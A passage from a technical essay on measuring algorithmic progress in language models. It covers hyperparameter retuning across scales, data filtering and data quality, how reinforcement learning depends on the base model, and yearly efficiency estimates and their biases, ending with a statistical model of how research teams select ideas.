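| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the advantage shrank as models grew, but with tuned settings it increased. The shared weight decay was too strong for both versions, especially the constant one, but it was closer to the best value in the larger models. The advantage therefore shrank mostly because the baseline improved.

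The trend after tuning is less certain than the effect of tuning itself. All the models were tiny, Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes, and some of the best values lay outside the range tested. Predicting the largest model's settings from the two smaller sizes also raised the loss by 0.0014 for constant decay and 0.0020 for Muon-SW. These errors are large compared with the advantage, which is only 0.0051.

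A single setting can determine whether an optimizer's gain over AdamW grows or shrinks with scale. ADANA has a parameter, κ, that controls how strongly it uses older gradients. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, ADANA's gain over AdamW grew with scale when κ was 0.85 and declined when κ was 0.80 or lower. A team that tested only the lower values would have concluded that ADANA's benefit fades in large models.

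The best safeguard is to retune at the largest scale tested, as Qiu and colleagues did by doubling and halving their settings. Doing this for just the learning rate and weight decay takes four extra runs per optimizer. A team with enough compute for only one run per optimizer at that scale can't tell whether a speedup has shrunk or the optimizer's settings no longer suit the model.

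## Training data and reinforcement learning

Experiments on architectures and optimizers usually hold the training data fixed, so they can't measure savings from better data. Those savings may be very large. Epoch AI doubts that the algorithmic differences between GPT-2 and a recent model such as DeepSeek-V3 are big enough to explain the efficiency gains researchers have estimated, and thinks many of those gains come from better data.

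Developers once trained models on web pages with little curation. They now use heavily processed and synthetic text that targets the skills they want, including those that benchmarks measure. They also spend a lot on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Qwen3, a 2025 family of models, has almost the same architecture as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. However, Qwen3 was also trained on much more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

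Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can save even more compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. This is a roughly 30-fold gain, not counting the compute used to train BERT. According to Epoch AI, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones.

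### Old and new recipes on old and new data

An experiment published in September 2026 combined old and new model recipes with old and new datasets, using one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe consisted of the architecture, optimizer, starting weights and training schedule. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a classifier.

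Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and read 2,048 tokens at a time. The experimenters used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens for each combination. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. These were the gains at 10^19 FLOP:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total CEG |
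|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Better model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both together | 1.57 | about 15 |

Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, about three times the joint figure. The experimenters nevertheless concluded that data and recipes hardly interact. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and found that fixed effects for each recipe and each dataset, added together, explained 88% of the variance in scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because large differences between datasets can produce a high percentage even when some pairs interact, and the experimenters trained each combination in this grid only once. Also, effects that add in benchmark points multiply in compute only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

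The NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at the smaller compute budgets and worse at the largest. Although the Pile is newer than OpenWebText, it did much worse, probably because its patents, legal opinions and medical papers are of little use for the OLMES questions. Gains from data therefore depend partly on how well the text suits the test.

For small models and public web text, the experiment supports the view that better data saved more compute than better recipes. It did not include synthetic data, expert-written examples or reinforcement learning, which are a large part of the argument about data. It also began with a Transformer and tried to give every combination its best balance of parameters and tokens, so it did not measure the effect of moving from LSTMs to Transformers or of the Chinchilla correction, the two changes to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the historical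 gain.

The experimenters expect a different split at the frontier. Many changes to models are meant to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into the available memory, and these problems are smaller at 10^19 FLOP. Poor text also harms small models more than large ones, because small models have less spare capacity. And the largest runs need a lot of text, because developers often train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount to get good performance from a model that costs less to run.

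The growth in dataset size has the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs about 58 billion tokens and would need more than six passes through OpenWebText. The advantage of modern datasets over OpenWebText could therefore grow with scale, even if the benefit of strict filtering shrinks.

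### When filtering stops helping

Filtering training text raises its average quality but leaves less of it. This doesn't hurt a small training run, which uses only a fraction of the available text, but a large run uses up the filtered text and has to repeat it. Repeated text improves a model less and less after about four passes. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, while a Chinchilla-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion.

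Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They couldn't train on the whole of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Share of text kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
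| Little repetition within a document | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each dataset, tuning the weight decay, and measured the average loss on three collections of cleaner text. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to overtake the four looser filters, even with 100 billion tokens of training. With 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered datasets, and did so earlier with larger models. The smallest filtered dataset might have done worse only because it had just 14 million tokens, so they repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and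 the unfiltered sample still did better.

A filter's CEG over unfiltered text starts above 1 at small compute budgets, falls to 1 at the budget where both datasets give the same best loss, and then drops below 1. Eventually, training on unfiltered text reaches a loss that filtered text can't reach with any amount of compute.

The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to overtake RefinedWeb rises quickly with the size of the text sample. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion, so a 15-fold larger sample needed about 150 times as much training. With 80 million parameters, unfiltered text did not overtake RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

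Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that training on unfiltered text would beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs they cite. They made the estimate once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes through the text. Both assumptions give about the same compute, but by the usual formula C ≈ 6ND, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and the second one with about 170 trillion. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text. The direction of the trend is well supported, but a developer planning a run in the next few years should still filter.

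Repetition may not be the only reason that larger runs favour looser filters. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models saw each document only once, and the best choice was to keep the top 3% of documents at 10^20 FLOP and the top 30% at 10^23. These numbers are approximate, since the paper also gives the best share as proportional to C^0.25, where C is compute, which would mean a 5.6-fold increase over this range instead of a tenfold one. When the researchers trained a model of fixed size for longer, the best share changed much more slowly. This suggests that larger models are better at learning from noisy text, whether or not the text repeats.

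*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with a quality classifier but finds no clear trend in the best threshold after accounting for random variation. It suggests that the other result depends on extrapolation. Mohri and colleagues have the stronger evidence for a crossover, though at much smaller scales, because they compared filters with no filter and trained until further training on the text brought little improvement.

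### Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics or coding exercises. It usually writes several answers to each problem. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the answers are all wrong or all right, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

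If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16. That is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 0.16% when p is 0.01%. Nearly all of a weak model's compute therefore goes to attempts that teach it nothing. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

Results on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, show how much the base model matters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a score of 71.0% for reinforcement learning applied directly to DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model, and 47.0% for a 32-billion-parameter base model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's finished reasoning model scored 72.6%, so the smaller model was capable of a high score but did not reach it through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement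 learning later brought a newer base model with only 7 billion parameters to 56.4%, so the number of parameters alone evidently doesn't set the limit.

The most systematic measurements come from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and ran reinforcement learning on puzzles from 36 different starting points. Their results fit the formula

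R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀C_RL − 20)

where R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the loss after pretraining (the initial training on human games) and C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The slope g is the improvement from each tenfold increase in that compute. It rose with the number of pretraining tokens, T, and more weakly with the number of parameters, N. Longer pretraining thus gave a model a better result at a given amount of reinforcement learning and also made further reinforcement learning more productive. Shen and colleagues saw both effects again in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text before teaching it to solve problems.

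The link between the two stages affects how a developer should divide compute between them. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

These experiments show that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, but they measure it in percentage points. A percentage point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute, so a rising slope doesn't prove a rising CEG. On easy puzzles, the slope even fell for the stronger models, because they were already close to a perfect score.

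### Methods that change the speed and methods that change the ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mainly on mathematics with a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

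Some choices mainly changed how quickly training approached its performance ceiling. One scheduling method reached about the same ceiling sooner by reducing the time that chips spent idle. Khatri and colleagues captured this saving because they measured compute in GPU-hours; a count of FLOP would have missed it. Other choices raised the ceiling, such as using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which increased it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final results, so shorter answers and smaller batches would have looked better in a short experiment.

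A higher ceiling produces a strongly scale-dependent gain. If two methods have the same R₀, C_mid and B but different ceilings, the curve implies

CEG = ((A_new − R)/(A_old − R))^(1/B)

With ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61 and B equal to 2, the gain is 1.3 at a success rate of 0.40, 2.3 at 0.50 and 3.2 at 0.51. Above 0.52 the gain is undefined, because the old method never reaches those rates. Real methods also differ in speed, which this example ignores.

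The gain also depends on the rest of the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and reversed them one at a time, most versions had similar performance ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they improved. In the combined recipe, the precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. The larger model outperformed the smaller one using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

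Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted its progress to 100,000. Such predictions are less reliable outside the problems used in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model and fitted the results with both an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable at first. When the runs were extended to almost twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less stable. A short run may therefore not show whether a method has a ceiling or where that ceiling is.

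### What reasoning training was worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg roughly estimated the total gain. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their benchmark scores. They then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

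Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed roughly half of that gain to reasoning training and half to longer answers. Since gains multiply, a tenfold gain would mean about threefold from each. Extended thinking also made the model's answers 10 to 20 times longer, and a CEG based on training compute doesn't include the extra compute needed to generate them.

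The estimate is also uncertain because Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on. Their curve attributes all the progress between earlier models to compute, although better pretraining methods must have contributed, so the estimate could be too low. The benefit also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and performance improved little on creative writing and on guessing where a photo was taken.

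An estimate for a few large models can't show how the gain changes with scale. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, but it finds no conclusive evidence and no study that gives the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reinforcement learning as a function of compute. Such a function would need at least three inputs: the compute used for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. The result would also depend on the data and training stages in between. Forethought adds that the main value of reinforcement learning may be in tasks unlike those used in training, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure this.

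The same reinforcement learning run can have a CEG above 1 when the model gets one attempt at each problem and below 1 when it gets a thousand. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on single attempts at AIME 2024 but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, the single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once also rose, from 34% to 51%.

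## The measured rate of algorithmic progress when gains depend on compute

Controlled experiments compare a few algorithms at a time, usually in small models. To estimate how fast algorithms have improved overall, researchers mostly rely on records of models already trained. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a score that is comparable across years. By most estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold each year. But researchers can hardly tell from these records whether the gains come from a steady supply of new ideas or from a few old ideas that save more compute in bigger runs.

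### Estimating a yearly rate from past models

One method fixes a level of capability and tracks how much compute successive models needed to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute required halved every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and every 6.9 months at the level of Gopher. Such trends usually rest on a handful of models, and the results can be absurd. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold (5^12) gain in a year.

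Ho and colleagues preferred a statistical model that fits performance to scale and date together:

L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

where L, N and D are the loss, parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the time in years. The rates n and d describe how quickly better algorithms make each parameter and each token more useful. Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. They fitted the formula to models from a collection of 231, using published losses on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. The fitted values put n at about 0.06 and d at about 0.9, so effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year. The split between n and d is unreliable, since neither is statistically significant alone.

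Their main estimate is that effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the widely quoted 22,000-fold gain, or about 3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same total for 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset, which would make it only 2.5-fold a year. Over nine years, the interval for the doubling time translates into a gain of anywhere from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues also warn that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain.

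Later studies use newer models and broader tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to analyse 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds a 7.5-fold gain common to all developers between the earliest and latest thirds of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's survey of the field also lists 2025 estimates by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

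| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, with updated data) |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability | 16 | 2–200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed capability | 10 | 2–400 (across capability levels) |
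| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Statistical model with developer effects | about 3.5 | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while Epoch AI's judgement includes reinforcement learning and other later training. All of these numbers combine gains from better algorithms with gains from better data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than any other input to a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself.

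Studies disagree partly because they follow different models. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer used to reach a normalized score of 15% fell 50-fold, although the gain common to all developers was only 7.5-fold. When smaller developers were included, the fall was about 8,000-fold. A method that follows the most efficient model at each date therefore reflects unusual models and developers as well as general progress.

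### When rising budgets look like new ideas

Training compute and algorithms have improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues modelled capability as

capability = k·ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama family, which shared a training recipe, and found a gain of 6 times a year. When they estimated k from all the models without accounting for date, it came out higher, because the larger models also tended to have better algorithms. The estimated gain then fell to 2.7 times a year. A regression that fitted compute and date at the same time gave 20. The underlying collection of models was the same, so most of this difference comes from how each calculation divides the credit.

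Scale-dependent gains make the problem worse. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. On their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.28 or 0.39, depending on which of the two models' compute is counted. Even without new discoveries, the advantage rises by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year if budgets keep growing at that rate.

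The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up until 2025, which increased the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM tenfold. A statistical estimate could count this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement, or about 39% a year (the essay says 50%), although the algorithm had not changed since 2018.

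This happens because Ho and colleagues' main formula uses the same scaling exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. The shared exponents are too shallow for Transformers, so later and larger models do better than the formula predicts from their size. The date is the only other thing in the formula that can explain the surplus. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with exponents that changed over time, which predicted held-out data almost as well, so the historical records provide little evidence for or against scale-dependence.

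Comparisons at a fixed capability should be less vulnerable. Once developers have switched to Transformers, larger training runs elsewhere don't change the compute a Transformer needs to match GPT-2's performance. Such comparisons still show large gains among Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original seven years earlier. Both models are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain this 600-fold saving. The essay's author, who disclaims any expertise, offers a rough guess that it came from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains recent progress more easily than scale-dependence does, because capabilities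 kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

### Selection bias

Ho and colleagues' formula also treats all models released on the same date as having equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the results, because algorithms differ between developers, who choose their compute budgets partly according to how well their algorithms work.

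If the developers with the best algorithms in a given year also train on the most data, some of the improvement from their algorithms will look like an effect of the data. The fit will then overestimate β, the benefit of more data. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so it will be too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the estimated rate will be too high. Either pattern is plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both algorithms and data collection, but a company that already leads its rivals may see no reason to pay for a larger training run.

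Whitfill simulated the problem with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' records, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on Whitfill's assumption about how much developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that the historical estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues' fit gives a β of about 0.04, while experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. From this difference, Whitfill makes a first-pass calculation that the yearly growth rate is overstated ninefold. Because growth compounds, correcting the rate would shrink a 22,000-fold gain over nine years to about threefold. That seems too small, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain since the LSTM even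 in tiny models. Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data.

Whitfill's premise that developers differ is well supported. Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate efficiency for each major developer and found that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Their method removes the bias from lasting differences between developers. But even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The estimate is still biased if developers use their best recipes for unusually large or small training runs.

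Estimating the benefit of compute within one model family avoids this problem, because the recipe stays the same. However, Ho, Denain and colleagues had only three suitable families, all from Meta, with four models each. The implied rates were 4, 5 and 20 times a year, depending on the family.

### Accounting for the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold estimate by adding up known innovations. Extrapolating their small experiments to typical 2023 compute, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360. Because gains multiply, they measured each innovation's share of the total in logarithms:

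| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split of parameters and data | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88%, and both gains depend on scale. The reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations they did not study, or errors in the scaling exponents.

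The same innovations improve efficiency much less in small models. At a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, all the changes tested gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying this by outside estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for data and about 1.6 for tokenizers gives a total of 75.8, about 290 times smaller than 22,000. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected from Moore's law.

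The small-scale total includes data and tokenizers, but the reconstruction for 2023 leaves them out because the estimates are so uncertain. Including them would raise the reconstruction to about 16,000 and almost close the gap between the two totals.

Even so, the close match would be weak evidence, because both totals are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The difference in slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly is stronger evidence for scale-dependence.

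Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller role for the Transformer, a 7.2-fold gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage grew with compute, their estimate of other progress over time would have included much of that growth.

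### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, identical in design but trained with more compute each year. They assume that mixture-of-experts always halves the compute a dense Transformer would need. The gain over dense Transformers therefore stays at 2, and the rate of progress is 0%. The gain over LSTMs also includes the Transformer's growing advantage, so it rises by about 63% a year, for example from 100 to about 1,150 over five years.

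Both rates describe the same models. The 63% rate correctly measures growth in the compute a developer would need to match each new model with an LSTM. But a developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing from that growth except the usual benefit of training with more compute. A forecaster who multiplies a 63% annual gain by the growth in compute and applies the result to a Transformer's scaling curve would count part of the benefit of scaling twice.

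Forethought used the reconstruction to compare algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2025 with rising and constant compute. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 13 months.

These figures come from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues. The newest version roughly halves the total for 2023, and halving the 21,400 as well would lengthen the doubling time by only half a month. The newest version also supports the constant-compute figure. On its fitted curves, a modern Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP is about 90 times as efficient as an LSTM, and the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts raises this to about 180.

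Nearly all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP comes from the switch to the Transformer, so the 13-month doubling time does not reflect a steady pace of discovery. The remaining changes in the reconstruction that don't depend on scale improve efficiency by a factor of 2.6 over eight years, a doubling time of nearly six years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out better data and anything invented after 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for up to a tenfold gain from learning algorithms after the Transformer, or about 30% a year, also without counting data.

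### Tests that could separate the explanations

Ho, Denain and colleagues propose measuring how much capability improves at several fixed training budgets. Capability should rise at the same rate at every budget if gains are scale-independent, and faster at larger budgets if newer algorithms have steeper scaling curves.

Ho, Denain and colleagues made a rough attempt to test for scale-dependence with existing models, using budgets from about 10^23 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, where 0.55 units is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate showed no clear trend with budget, but each estimate used only 3 to 10 models. The comparison also started from models that were at the frontier when they were released, so the smaller budgets mostly represent earlier years. The researchers concluded that they did not have enough data for the test.

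The timing of improvements at a fixed budget would also help identify their source. If the Transformer explains most of the gain, performance should jump when developers adopt it and then level off, whereas a steady supply of new ideas or better data should keep raising it. The experiment that combined recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 found a gain of 57% a year at 10^19 FLOP, mostly from data, even though every recipe was a Transformer. Repeating the experiment at 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP would show whether that rate depends on scale, without relying on developers' choices of budget.

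To deal with selection bias, Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The alternative is to find an event that changed developers' budgets without affecting the quality of their algorithms. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might qualify if it did not also disrupt the research.

Past models can't show what researchers would have invented under different conditions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected their budgets to keep growing. Under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might instead look for ways to improve small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The lack of measured progress at small budgets would then partly reflect a lack of effort, and progress under such a limit could be faster than past data suggest.

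## More experiments, larger experiments and the choice of ideas

A team with a larger research compute budget can test more ideas at the same experiment scale, test its ideas in larger runs, or repeat and tune each test more carefully. Larger runs and better tuning help the team choose among ideas more reliably, because they make each test a better guide to how an idea will perform at the target scale. Testing more ideas at the same scale does not make that choice more reliable.

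### A simple model of selection

A simplified model shows the trade-off. Its numbers are illustrations, not measurements. A team tests n ideas once each and adopts the one that looks best. Each idea has a true gain, the logarithm of its CEG at the target scale, and σ is the standard deviation of the true gains. ρ is the correlation between an idea's test result and its true gain. If results and gains follow a joint normal distribution, the adopted idea beats the average idea by an expected

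ρ·σ·e(n)

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before.

Animal and plant breeders use the same formula. In *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*, Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa (2019) write a breeder's expected progress as the product of three things: how strictly the breeder selects, how much genetic merit varies, and how well the breeder's measurements correlate with merit. The species' rate of reproduction limits how strictly a breeder can select, and nobody controls the variation, so breeders can usually gain the most by improving the correlation. An AI team is limited by compute, which it can use either to test more candidates or to improve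 the correlation.

Suppose the budget pays for 1,000 small runs, 100 runs ten times larger, or 10 runs a hundred times larger, and that larger runs have a higher ρ:

| Relative size of each run | ρ | Ideas tested | Expected gain | Ideas tested with ten times the budget | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62σ | 10,000 | 1.93σ |
| 10 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.01σ | 1,000 | 2.59σ |
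| 100 | 0.95 | 10 | 1.46σ | 100 | 2.38σ |

With the original budget, the medium runs are best. The team can test many ideas with small runs, but the results are a poor guide to which ideas are good. Large runs give better information, but the team can test too few ideas with them.

To convert these gains into compute, we assume that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1.2 and that the average idea makes training worse, with a CEG of 0.8. The adopted idea then has an expected log gain equivalent to a CEG of 1.08 with small runs, 1.15 with medium runs and 1.04 with large runs.

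The winning idea's true gain also tends to be smaller than it first appears. The best of 1,000 small runs looks 3.24 standard deviations better than average, but if the correlation ρ between small-run results and true gains is 0.5, the idea's true gain is only 1.62 standard deviations above average. The rest of its apparent lead came from luck or an advantage that exists only in small models. With a ρ of 0.95, the true lead is only 5% smaller than the apparent one.

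### Spending a tenfold increase

The best use of extra compute depends on how the team was spending its budget before. A team that had been testing 1,000 ideas in small runs could test 10,000 ideas, which would raise its expected gain from 1.62σ to 1.93σ. Alternatively, it could keep the same 1,000 ideas and make each run ten times larger, which would raise the expected gain to 2.59σ. Larger runs are the better choice here as long as they raise ρ from 0.5 to at least 0.6.

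A team that has been testing 100 ideas in medium runs should use ten times the budget to test more ideas rather than to make the runs larger. Testing 1,000 ideas in medium runs gives 2.59σ, while testing 100 in large runs gives 2.38σ. Even a perfect test of 100 ideas would give only 2.51σ. At 100 times the original budget, testing 10,000 ideas in medium runs would give 3.08σ, the same as testing 1,000 in large runs.

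Drug companies face a similar choice when they screen molecules in the laboratory before testing them on patients. The inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far faster. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) use a mathematical model of screening to explain how this could happen. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the clinical result by 0.1 improved the success rate of the chosen molecules more than screening ten times as many did. When the correlation was very low, even a thousandfold increase in screening made little difference.

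In the machine-learning illustration, similarly, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps a team testing 1,000 ideas about as much as testing ten times as many ideas would. Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug companies used up the diseases for which they had good laboratory tests and were left with diseases for which the tests were worse. That hypothesis concerns the history of one industry, but the arithmetic applies wherever people search a large set of candidates for a few good ones.

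### Repeating and tuning the tests

Repeating runs reduces only random error. Suppose that half the variation in small-run results comes from chance, such as the order of the training data, and that ρ is 0.5 with one run per idea. Averaging ten runs per idea would raise ρ to 0.67. With its original budget, the team could test 100 ideas this way and expect a gain of 1.69σ, which is slightly better than testing 1,000 ideas once but worse than the 2.01σ from testing 100 ideas in runs ten times larger. However often the team repeated its small runs, ρ could not rise above 0.71, because some ideas perform differently in small and large models.

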